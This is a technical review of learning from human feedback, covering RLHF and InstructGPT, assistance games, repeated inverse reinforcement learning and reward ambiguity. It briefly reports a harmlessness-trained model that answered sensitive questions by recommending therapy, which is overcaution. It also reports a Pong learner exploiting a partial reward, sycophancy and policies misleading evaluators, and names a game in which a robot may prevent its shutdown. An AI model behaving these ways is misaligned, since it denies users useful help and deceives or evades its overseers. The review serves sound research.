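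Christiano and colleagues then collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The results were poor, and in Pong the learner sometimes avoided losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the objective from early play, and the learner maximised that part. A program generated the comparisons in this test from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the failure. It happened because the clips showed only early play, and the learner's behaviour had since changed.

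### InstructGPT

OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word on web pages, in 2020. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story when given the same request.

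OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers that GPT-3 learned to imitate on about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. Ranking nine replies uses a contractor's time efficiently because it yields 36 comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained the policy to score highly on the reward model across 31,000 prompts, with the penalty described above.

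The contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's on 85% of prompts from new customers, and on 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 carefully chosen examples to follow. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the reply should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

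InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code, although more than 96% of its training data was in English and little of it was about code. This suggests that it had learned something broader than the tasks in the comparisons. But Ouyang and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate this and did not count how often the model succeeded.

Most of the comparisons were between replies from the model that imitated the contractors, and the rest came from later policies. A largely fixed set of comparisons was therefore enough for a big improvement, though the researchers didn't test whether fresher ones would have worked better. The result may differ from Pong because InstructGPT started with fluent answers and was penalised for straying from them, whereas the Pong player started with random moves.

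Some of InstructGPT's mistakes probably came from its human teachers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what the model knows, and the reward model learned to favour hedging.

### Refreshing the comparisons in rounds

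As a policy improves, its replies become unlike the ones people judged at first. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the usual remedy, in which people judge the improved policy's replies, developers retrain the reward model and the policy, and the cycle repeats. The survey calls this effective but expensive and slow.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic retrained their models on new human feedback roughly once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about whatever they liked and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. To test whether fresher data helped, the researchers trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the start of the project and another on the same number, drawn equally from the start of the project, a model that picked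 the best of several drafts, and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

The datasets were the same size, so more data can't explain the difference. But the newer comparisons may also have been better, since Bai and colleagues think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved over the project. The mixture also included drafts picked by a reward model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly rounds.

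The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of the early pairs but 67% of those from the weekly rounds, where both replies tended to be good. Because these later comparisons are harder to predict, further training is likely to bring smaller gains, even with fresh feedback.

Collecting new data doesn't help if people are asked the wrong question. To make the model harmless, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke it and then pick the *more* harmful of two replies. At one stage, the resulting policies answered almost any sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. The comparisons had shown what to avoid, but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like, such as one that explains the danger and tries to talk the person out of it. The researchers recommended asking people to pick the best reply instead.

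Newer work also supports collecting feedback on what the learner currently does. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a method that gathered choices during training needed 20,000 of them to reach a result that took more than 200,000 with a fixed dataset. The paper also projects a thousandfold reduction in the choices needed at a million choices, but this is an extrapolation. *CroCo* (2026) found that a language model gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from preferences about another model's text, whereas preferences about its own text improved it in most test settings. This suggests that fresh feedback is valuable because it concerns the learner's own behaviour, and that collecting it recently isn't enough.

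### What a preference rate measures

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced none of that data agreed on 77.3%. At Anthropic, crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63%, when random choices would have produced 50% agreement.

There are two ways to read a figure like 72.6%. Suppose that one reply in each pair really is better and that every contractor spots it with probability $p$, making mistakes independently. Two contractors then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.726 if $p$ is about 0.84. On this reading the disagreement is noise, and more votes per pair would remove it. But contractors may also want different things from a reply, in which case no number of votes will reveal the right answer. OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so its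 data can seldom show which explanation applies to a particular pair. (Disagreement of this kind is one source of the ambiguity that the theory sections examine.)

The learned preferences carry over to other, similar people. Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors in the excluded group 69.6% of the time. Contractors who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, at about the same rate as those who had.

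The labelers had not written the customers' prompts, so they guessed what each customer wanted from the text alone, following instructions from OpenAI's researchers. They put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned somewhat different criteria from those the researchers later used to judge the policy. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to a specific group of people rather than to human values in general.

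An 85% preference rate therefore means that these contractors, reading two replies under these instructions, would pick InstructGPT's in 85 of 100 pairs. It doesn't measure how much better the replies were, and a reply can win by sounding right. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, which they could have discovered with a click. (Sycophancy in public chatbots and policies that learn to mislead their evaluators are more serious versions of this problem.)

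Following instructions more reliably can also be harmful. When researchers told InstructGPT to be toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that it carries out harmful requests.

### Automatic checks, AI judges and written specifications

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of feedback. For some tasks, a program can evaluate the result more cheaply than a person can, by running tests on code or checking the answer to a sum. People still decide what the tests cover, and code that passes them all may be impossible for a colleague to read.

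Developers can also build comparisons without asking people to judge the outputs. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent by having it attempt each task several times, then pairing the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest-scoring. This produced about 21,000 pairs. The training method, direct preference optimisation, needs no separate reward model. It makes the preferred attempt more likely relative to the rejected one, while keeping the agent close to its starting behaviour.

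Another language model can also do the judging. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, people write a set of principles instead of making thousands of separate choices, and a model uses those principles to criticise and compare replies. People's own comparisons are still useful for qualities such as tact, which no test captures well. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* credits RLHF with making language models more helpful, truthful and controllable.

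A written statement of intended behaviour is itself a feedback channel. OpenAI publishes one, the Model Spec, and explains its latest revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). The company wants its models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The revised Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, which makes them strong evidence of the true objective but not identical to it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

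A passage in OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), criticises models for following instructions "only literally" or optimising for "immediate approval". It also warns against a model privately deciding what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it shouldn't act as if she had already changed her mind.

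Unlike a button press, a document like this can cover cases that have never come up. Sumers and colleagues found that descriptions have the same advantage over instructions. The document can still leave the hard cases open. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, objects that in many of the new examples several principles support the same answer, so the examples don't show a reader or a model what to do when the principles conflict.

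Developers also have to train on a published specification before it can change a model's policy. OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec and that it was exploring training methods to bring them closer to it, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

### Learning one user's preferences

Reward models and specifications describe what a company or a group of raters wants, but individual users have different preferences. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps written notes about each user. When a request is unclear and the notes don't help, the agent asks a question before acting. If it gets something wrong, the user corrects it and it revises the notes. Consulting the notes changes how the agent behaves without changing the underlying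 language model.

Suppose Kate tells the agent her favourite drink is Coke. Later she says she is sleepy and asks for a drink, and the agent brings a Coke. She replies that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and the agent records the exception. It had no reason to ask beforehand, because it seemed to have her preference in its notes already.

The researchers tested the agent on household errands for 40 simulated users and on online shopping for 20. They gave the users unusual tastes so that common sense wouldn't reveal the right choice. After a period of learning, the agent had to handle new requests from its notes alone, without any feedback. The users' preferences then changed, and the agent went through another period of learning and another test. These are the success rates in the two tests:

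| Agent | Errands, original preferences | Errands, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The agent that could only ask questions did worse on errands after people's preferences changed than an agent with no notes. Once it had written down a preference, it no longer treated the request as ambiguous and stopped asking, so it kept serving Coke to people who now preferred Sprite. Corrections fixed this because they didn't depend on the agent detecting that it might be wrong.

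Adding questions to corrections improved the final success rates only slightly, and on errands with changed preferences the half-point difference is within the margin of error. The questions were more useful at the start, when they saved users from a run of wrong guesses. Even with both, the agent failed almost 60% of the first shopping tests. In these tests, it had to pick one of three products or none, and a single unacceptable feature ruled a product out.

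This test comes closer to the stronger standard for successful teaching than a preference rate does, because the requests were new and the researchers knew what each user wanted. But the researchers used language models to simulate the users and a fixed set of rules to judge the purchases. The simulated users also answered every question and corrected every mistake, which real chatbot users rarely do.

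## Theory: what continuing interaction can guarantee

A car that steered half a degree off course on a straight road 600 kilometres long would finish about 5 kilometres from its destination. If the driver steered back to the middle every 100 metres, the car would never be more than about 90 centimetres off. Using control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, engineers can prove for many kinds of movement that a controller with sensors will reach its goal despite any disturbance up to a certain size, such as a gust of wind. A plan fixed in advance usually has no such guarantee, because some pattern of gusts would push the system off course.

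The same reasoning supports teaching a machine for as long as it acts. A reward function written once is like a plan fixed in advance, because it has to specify the right behaviour for every situation that will ever arise. But what people want from a machine changes with their circumstances and technology, and they can't predict those changes any better than a driver can predict the wind, so a machine that acts for a long time has to keep learning what they want. The table-clearing robot can track the table with its cameras, but it can learn its owner's wishes only from her behaviour. She needn't press a button every few minutes if the robot can learn from what she does anyway.

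One weakness of the analogy is that a driver knows her destination and needs sensors only to stay on course, whereas people may not know their own goal. The owner may not know whether she wants a robot to open her post until one has done it for a month. Her early feedback would then reflect a passing reaction, and a robot that followed it could influence what she ends up wanting. The argument also shows only that feedback is needed, not how much is enough.

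### A limit on the number of corrections

DAgger's guarantee concerned a single task that the robot practised repeatedly. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a learner that faces an endless series of different tasks and receives a correction whenever it falls short. Each task has its own known reward $R_t$, such as points for parking a car. The human also has preferences that apply to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours' cars. An unknown list of numbers, $\theta_\star$, describes these preferences, and the right behaviour maximises $\theta_\star + R_t$.

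The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best possible one by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, the human demonstrates what she would have done, and this counts as one mistake. Even if an adversary picks the tasks, the total number of mistakes is at most

$$2d(d+1)\,\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the number of unknown numbers in $\theta_\star$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, on a scale where each number lies between −1 and 1, the limit is about 100 corrections for three unknowns, 1,065 for ten and 121,000 for a hundred. It doesn't depend on how many tasks there are, so a learner with ten unknowns that performs a million tasks must get at least 998,935 of them right to within the tolerance.

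The proof treats every candidate for $\theta_\star$ as a point in a $d$-dimensional space. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains all the candidates still in play, and acts as if the one at the centre, $c$, were correct. Suppose the human corrects it. By her true preferences, her behaviour beats the learner's by more than $\epsilon$. By the preferences at the centre, the learner's behaviour looked at least as good as hers. If $x_H$ and $x_L$ describe how much time the two policies spend in each state, subtracting one fact from the other gives

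$$(\theta_\star - c)\cdot(x_H - x_L) > \epsilon$$

The true objective therefore lies on a known side of a hyperplane through the ellipsoid's centre. The learner discards the other side and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid.

Each cut multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, a reduction of at least about 4.4% with ten unknowns. The reduction is less than half because the new ellipsoid must enclose the remaining piece and so includes some space outside it. A correction never removes a candidate whose numbers are all within $\epsilon/2$ of the truth, so the volume can't fall below a certain size. The limit on the number of corrections is the difference between the logarithms of the starting and minimum volumes, divided by the minimum decrease in log volume per correction.

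The learner can need far fewer demonstrations if it chooses the tasks itself. It can invent a task that offers a known reward for leaving a state, see whether the human leaves, and adjust the reward. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so seven are enough to determine them all to within 0.01. If an adversary chooses the tasks, any algorithm will make a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. Real life falls between these cases, since a household rarely tries to confuse its robot but won't plan its activities around teaching it either.

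The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The human's general preferences never change.
- The true objective is among the learner's candidates, so the learner must already know every state or feature that matters.
- The learner knows how each environment works and what the task's own reward is.
- The human notices every shortfall larger than $\epsilon$, and her demonstrations are optimal.

The robot arm that could not represent paper violates the second assumption, and the crowdworkers who preferred replies with broken web addresses would have violated the fourth. Amin, Jiang and Singh relax the last assumption a little. In one version, the human shows a single run instead of a complete policy, starting from the point where the learner erred, and the bound grows by a factor of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$.

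The first assumption matters most for the argument from control theory, because the theorem covers changes in the tasks but not in the person's wishes. If the owner goes paperless and starts wanting old letters cleared away, the robot may already have permanently discarded her new objective.

The limit also doesn't apply to the severity or timing of mistakes. The robot could clear plates correctly for ten years without learning anything about paper, then throw away the tax form as its fourth mistake. If the owner can inspect its plan beforehand, the mistake does no harm. If she sees only the result, the guarantee is that she won't have to teach the same lesson indefinitely.

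### The assistance game

In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the human waits for a mistake and then demonstrates. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model in which she can also act with the learner in mind. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It consists of

$$\langle S,\ \{A^H, A^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle$$

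$S$ is the set of states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot. $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that their actions in state $s$ lead to state $s'$. $\Theta$ is the set of possible objectives, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward if the objective is $\theta$. $P_0$ gives the probability of each starting state and objective, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

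The game starts with a state and an objective drawn at random from $P_0$, and only the human learns the objective. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. They share one reward, but the robot's policy can depend only on past states and actions, so it has to work out the objective from the human's behaviour. The robot tries to earn reward for her without adopting her desires. For example, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

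Because the reward is shared, the human gains from teaching and the robot gains from learning, although nothing in the definition mentions either. (The off-switch game, in which the robot can let a person turn it off or prevent her from doing so, builds on this model.)

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that the best teacher doesn't always act optimally. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

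Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she likes staples very slightly more. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples. A robot that expects this kind of behaviour concludes that $\theta$ is below one half, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values them about equally, and it makes 50 of each.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
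|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 on her own turn, she gains 4.10 on the robot's. For someone who prefers staples, making one of each is worthwhile as long as

$$1 + 50 \ge (2 + 90)(1 - \theta)$$

which holds when $\theta$ is at least 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92. If she ignored the robot, she would have a reason to make one of each only when $\theta$ was exactly one half. A robot that takes her two items as a plain record of what she likes best would therefore misjudge a skilled teacher.

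In this example, teaching helps most people very little. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, it raises the total from 69 to about 69.3, because most people's preferences are strong enough for two staples or two paperclips to convey them. The gain should be larger when an efficient demonstration leaves out more of what the robot needs to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with several attractive areas. An expert that ignored the robot went straight to the best area and stayed there, while an instructive demonstrator also visited the second-best. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot did clearly better after the instructive demonstrations. But the demonstrator was a program with an exact model of how the robot would interpret its actions.

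### Learning while acting

Reward modelling, as used for language models, separates learning what people want from acting on it. In an assistance game, one policy does both. Shah and colleagues (2020) argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* that this lets a robot plan around what it expects to find out later. For example, it can wash the plates while its owner is on the phone and leave the papers until she can answer a question about them.

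The robot also has no reason to ask a question unless the answer could change what it does. Suppose it finds an envelope that it thinks has a 30% chance of being important. The penalty is 20 for throwing away something important, 2 for leaving rubbish on the table, and 1 for interrupting the owner. Throwing the envelope away has an expected penalty of 6 and leaving it has an expected penalty of 1.4, so the robot should ask, which has a penalty of only 1. If the chance were 2%, throwing the envelope away would have an expected penalty of 0.4, and the robot would do so without asking. On an evening with no paper on the table, it wouldn't ask about paper. A learner rewarded for reducing uncertainty in a separate training phase might keep asking about envelopes, even in a place where it is unlikely to find any, such as a canteen.

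Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two programs together to see whether such behaviour would develop without anyone programming it. The programs moved around a five-by-five grid, collecting one of two kinds of object. Only the first program, which stood in for a human, knew which kind to collect. The second, the assistant, had to infer it by watching. With a penalty of 0.4 points for each move the first program made, that program earned 1.2 points alone and the pair earned 3.6. A pair whose assistant was told the target earned 4.0, so having to infer it reduced the reward by only a tenth.

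In other versions, the assistant learned to seek information and ask questions through its movements. People who later took the first program's place scored significantly higher with the assistant than alone. This is encouraging evidence that the habits carry over to working with humans, though the assistant only had to discover which of two kinds of object to collect.

### When the human isn't teaching

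A robot that expects to be taught draws stronger conclusions from what it sees. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and must infer whether it may walk on the grass. A literal human takes any good route, so if grass is allowed, she uses it half the time. A pedagogic human would always walk on the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it is. If the robot starts with a probability of one half that grass is allowed and the person stays on the pavement, a robot that assumes she is literal lowers that probability to one third, and a robot that assumes she is pedagogic lowers it to zero. If she was literal, the second robot may have wrongly ruled out that grass is allowed.

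Assuming wrongly that someone is teaching turns out to be worse than assuming wrongly that she isn't. Let $U(H, R)$ be the shared payoff for a human and a robot. The literal robot $R_0$ is the best possible partner for the literal human $H_0$. The pedagogic human $H_1$ adapts to $R_0$ and does at least as well with it as $H_0$ did. The pedagogic robot $R_1$ is the best partner for $H_1$. It follows that

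$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$$

The first inequality holds because $R_0$ is the best partner for $H_0$, the second because $H_1$ improved on $H_0$, and the third because $R_1$ is the best partner for $H_1$. The result applies to every game with a shared payoff. (Both robots here try to infer the objective. They differ from Ho and colleagues' reward-maximising dogs, which never asked what their teachers meant.)

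Milli and Dragan then tested the two robots on demonstrations by 60 crowdworkers. They walked across a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous, giving eight possible reward functions. Some earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that its later score would add to their bonus. This second group tended to walk over several safe colours or circle back over safe tiles.

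The literal robot inferred the rewards more accurately from both groups. With people who were trying to teach, the difference was not statistically significant, but the theory had predicted that the pedagogic robot would do better. It did do better in simulations where the teacher behaved exactly as it assumed. Real teachers varied more, and the pedagogic model described only 70% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When the simulations included that mixture of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed, but this explains only part of the gap.

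Giving the robot a model that better predicts people's behaviour may not help it infer their objectives. Milli and Dragan construct a small dataset for which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, but assigns a lower probability to the objectives behind it (0.125 against 0.148). The first model predicts better because it does well on common actions that any robot would interpret correctly, but it is less informative about the ambiguous ones. A designer who chooses a teacher model by how well it predicts button presses could therefore end up with a robot that is worse at working out what the presses mean.

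These results weaken the case for robots that rely on skilful teaching, but not for skilful teaching itself. The payoff ranking also implies that people who learn to teach a literal robot will do at least as well with it as they did before learning. Milli and Dragan suggest building simple robots that people can learn to teach.

### Solving larger games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of policies needs to track only the current state and the robot's beliefs about the objective. This turns a two-player game into a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator, who tells the human what to do under each possible objective and the robot how to respond. The problem is still enormous, because with five actions and ten possible objectives, the coordinator must choose among $5^{10}$, or almost 10 million, plans for the human at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman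 Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a more efficient method that uses the fact that the human already knows the objective.

No coordinator exists in practice, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players to follow a set policy "clearly infeasible in reality". One way around this is to fix a model of how people behave and solve only the robot's half. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) does so for a robot that hears requests such as "Can you pass me the red key?" and combines them with the person's movements to infer her goal. This makes the problem manageable, but the robot's help is then only as good as its model of the person. (How far a learner can get without knowing how people err is a question about ambiguity.)

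*AssistanceZero* (2025) applied a similar approach to a much larger problem, helping people build structures in Minecraft, where there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The program plans ahead using a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the reward. People needed significantly fewer actions to finish a building with its help. The paper contrasts this kind of assistant with autocomplete tools, which predict a user's next step when they should complement it. The results show that assistance games can work beyond simple grid worlds, although a half-built house reveals much more about a person's goal than a clean table does.

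Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each round, the human sees something about the world that the assistant can't, and the assistant sees only the human's actions. They measure "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned and what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. They also prove that guaranteeing more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best result is computationally hard.

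A special case helps explain this number. Suppose the owner has ten hand signals and the robot knows 200 routines, each of which suits some evenings and not others. The pair should assign the signals to the ten routines that together suit the most evenings, but there are more than 20 quadrillion ways to choose ten. Repeatedly adding the routine that suits the most remaining evenings always achieves at least 63% of the best result, and no efficient method is known to guarantee more. The robot's difficulty here is in finding the best ten routines, not in understanding the owner, since it would remain even if both of them knew exactly how often each kind of evening occurred.

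### Many people and many objectives

An assistance game has one human, but several people may share a kitchen table. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people act and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. This gives each person a reason to mislead the robot. A housemate who mildly prefers a bare table could pretend to hate clutter so that the robot gives his wishes more weight. But to demonstrate a preference he doesn't have, he must forgo something he would have liked better, and the paper examines how far this discourages pretending.

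Even completely honest participants may need to communicate a great deal. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, who must reach approximate agreement on $M$ objectives. For each objective, any two agents' estimates of its expected value must end up within $\epsilon$ of each other with high probability. He proves that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

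$$M N^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$$

however intelligent they are. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Going from two agents and one objective to ten agents and a hundred objectives multiplies it by 2,500.

Nayebi also objects that the original assistance game assumes human and robot start with the same beliefs about which objectives are likely. In the paperclip example, the human could choose her two items well only because she knew the robot considered every value of $\theta$ equally probable. Without shared starting beliefs, agents in his model can still reach agreement, but his general method may need a number of messages that grows with the number of possible situations. If the agents have limited computing power and learn about each other by sampling, they may also miss rare disagreements. Finding one that occurs in one situation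 in a million would take on the order of a million samples.

He concludes that people should agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to convey all human values. The lower bound supports this conclusion if $M$ is extremely large, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. For smaller numbers, the bound is less of an obstacle. With ten agents, a hundred objectives and $\epsilon = 1/16$, it is 40,000 bits, ignoring a constant that the proof doesn't specify. That is only five kilobytes of data, but a person giving feedback with a two-button remote control would have to press a button 40,000 times.

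Many tasks also don't require the robot and the human to agree on every objective. Amin, Jiang and Singh's learner can stop making mistakes without ever identifying the human's preferences, provided the tasks it meets don't depend on the part it has wrong. If no stranger ever leaves a tax form on the owner's table, the robot and its owner could always disagree about the value of one without the robot making a mistake as a result.

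## Theory: what the teacher's signals leave undetermined

A teacher's signals can fit several objectives equally well, which leaves the objective ambiguous. This can happen when the lessons cover too few situations, the teacher makes mistakes that the learner can't recognise, the teacher sees only part of what happened, or the signals come from people who want different things. Most of the results below assume unlimited feedback, so more feedback of the same kind would not remove the limits they describe.

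### Two objectives that fit every lesson

The two rules that fitted all the owner's button presses can be written as reward functions. Objective A gives the robot 1 point for each dish it removes and subtracts 5 for each paper it moves. Objective B gives the robot 1 point for any object it removes.

| On the table | What the robot removes | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four dishes | Everything | 4 | 4 |
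| Three dishes and a paper | Only the dishes | 3 | 3 |
| Three dishes and a paper | Everything | −2 | 4 |

With four dishes and no paper, A and B give every possible outcome the same score, so the robot can't tell them apart through any feedback channel. With three dishes and a paper, a robot that learned A leaves the paper and a robot that learned B takes it. If the owner wants A, taking the paper lowers her score by 5 points.

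Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 which reward functions make a given behaviour the best one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their result. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward function $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

$R$ lists the reward of each state, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $P_\pi$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and $P_a$ contains the same probabilities when the person always takes action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the expected return from each state under the policy, so the condition means that departing from the policy for one step never increases the expected return. Infinitely many reward functions may satisfy this condition. One is always $R = 0$, because every policy is optimal when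 all rewards are zero.

### Harmless ambiguity

Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. A robot that learned 2 points per dish and −10 per paper would behave the same as one that learned 1 and −5. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same amount in every state, never changes which policies are best. The added amount must also apply to the state after the task ends, because a bonus only for each step before the end would give the learner a reason to delay finishing.

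Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. Ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the signals leads to the same result for that purpose. Potential shaping produces a large family of reward functions that pass this test when the purpose is finding the best policy. A designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, with 0 for the end of the task, and adds

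$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along any route the additions cancel, apart from the starting state's number, so all routes from the same start gain or lose the same amount.

If the dog two steps from its house has a discount factor of 0.9, and its three possible positions are numbered −2, −1 and 0, the formula gives a reward of 1.1 for the first step forward, −0.8 for a step back and 1 for entering the house. The discounted reward for walking straight in totals $1.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2$. The total for pacing for ever is $(1.1 - 0.72)/(1 - 0.81)$, which is also 2. Praise of this form therefore can't make pacing the better choice, and with any extra reward for being indoors, the dog would go inside.

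Other ambiguities matter only when conditions change. Suppose a robot puts glasses on a shelf and nine out of ten stay there. A reward of 1 for a standing glass and −4 for a broken one averages 0.5 per attempt, so the robot would behave the same way if it earned a flat 0.5 per attempt whatever the outcome. On a sloping shelf where half the glasses fall, the original reward averages −1.5, while the flat reward is still 0.5. A robot with the original reward would now leave the glasses alone, while one with the flat reward would keep breaking them.

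A more varied set of tasks can distinguish objective A from objective B, and one evening with a tax form would be enough. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can freely redesign how actions lead from one state to another needs only a few experiments to determine a person's reward function, up to its scale and an added constant. If only some environments are available, repeatedly choosing the most revealing one does nearly as well as the best possible selection. They exclude people who are indifferent to everything, because such a person might happen to behave as if she had preferences.

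### Choosing lessons and feedback channels

A learner can learn only from differences between behaviours that are possible in the environment where it is taught. If a robot cannot move any papers there, the number of papers moved is zero for both behaviours in every comparison, so any reward value for moving paper fits the feedback. Larian and colleagues generalise this argument to prove their result about single environments. If a second environment allows a difference that the first never does, some reward function fits all possible feedback in the first environment but is wrong in the second.

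In an experiment that varied the number of signals in one small grid, a single demonstration left only a narrow range of reward functions, and further demonstrations changed little. Comparisons narrowed the range steadily, and after 15 to 20 it was about as narrow as with demonstrations. Corrections and emergency stops still left a wide range after 20.

In a further test, a program chose the layouts of a simulated world that would rule out the most reward functions, then the most informative signals within those layouts. Larian and colleagues generated 50 layouts of a plain grid and 50 of a grid with lava, and held out ten of each for testing. With the program's choices, each channel alone led to perfect behaviour in the held-out plain grids and nearly perfect behaviour in the held-out lava grids. The same number of randomly chosen signals led to worse behaviour in every case.

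Mixing demonstrations with one other channel also gave nearly perfect results in both worlds. But the single channels had left almost no room for improvement, so the experiment can't show which mix is best. It gives better evidence that the choice of situations matters more than the choice of channel. Demonstrations needed the fewest layouts, 4.9 on average, compared with 6.9 for comparisons or corrections and 8.9 for emergency stops.

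The ranking of channels also depends on the task. With randomly chosen signals in the lava grids, emergency stops were more informative than comparisons. Entering the lava mattered most, and the stops tended to come just before the robot did so, whereas two random routes seldom differed in whether they touched the lava.

The program chose its lessons well because it already knew the true reward function and how every training layout worked. An owner who has never thought about tax forms wouldn't know to include one in a training layout.

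### A teacher who errs in unknown ways

If the owner leaves a cup on the table, she may want it there or she may have forgotten it. The learner needs to know which, and varied tasks may not settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including her biases, her forgetfulness and her false beliefs. An explanation of a policy $\pi$ is then a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that

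$$p(R) = \pi$$

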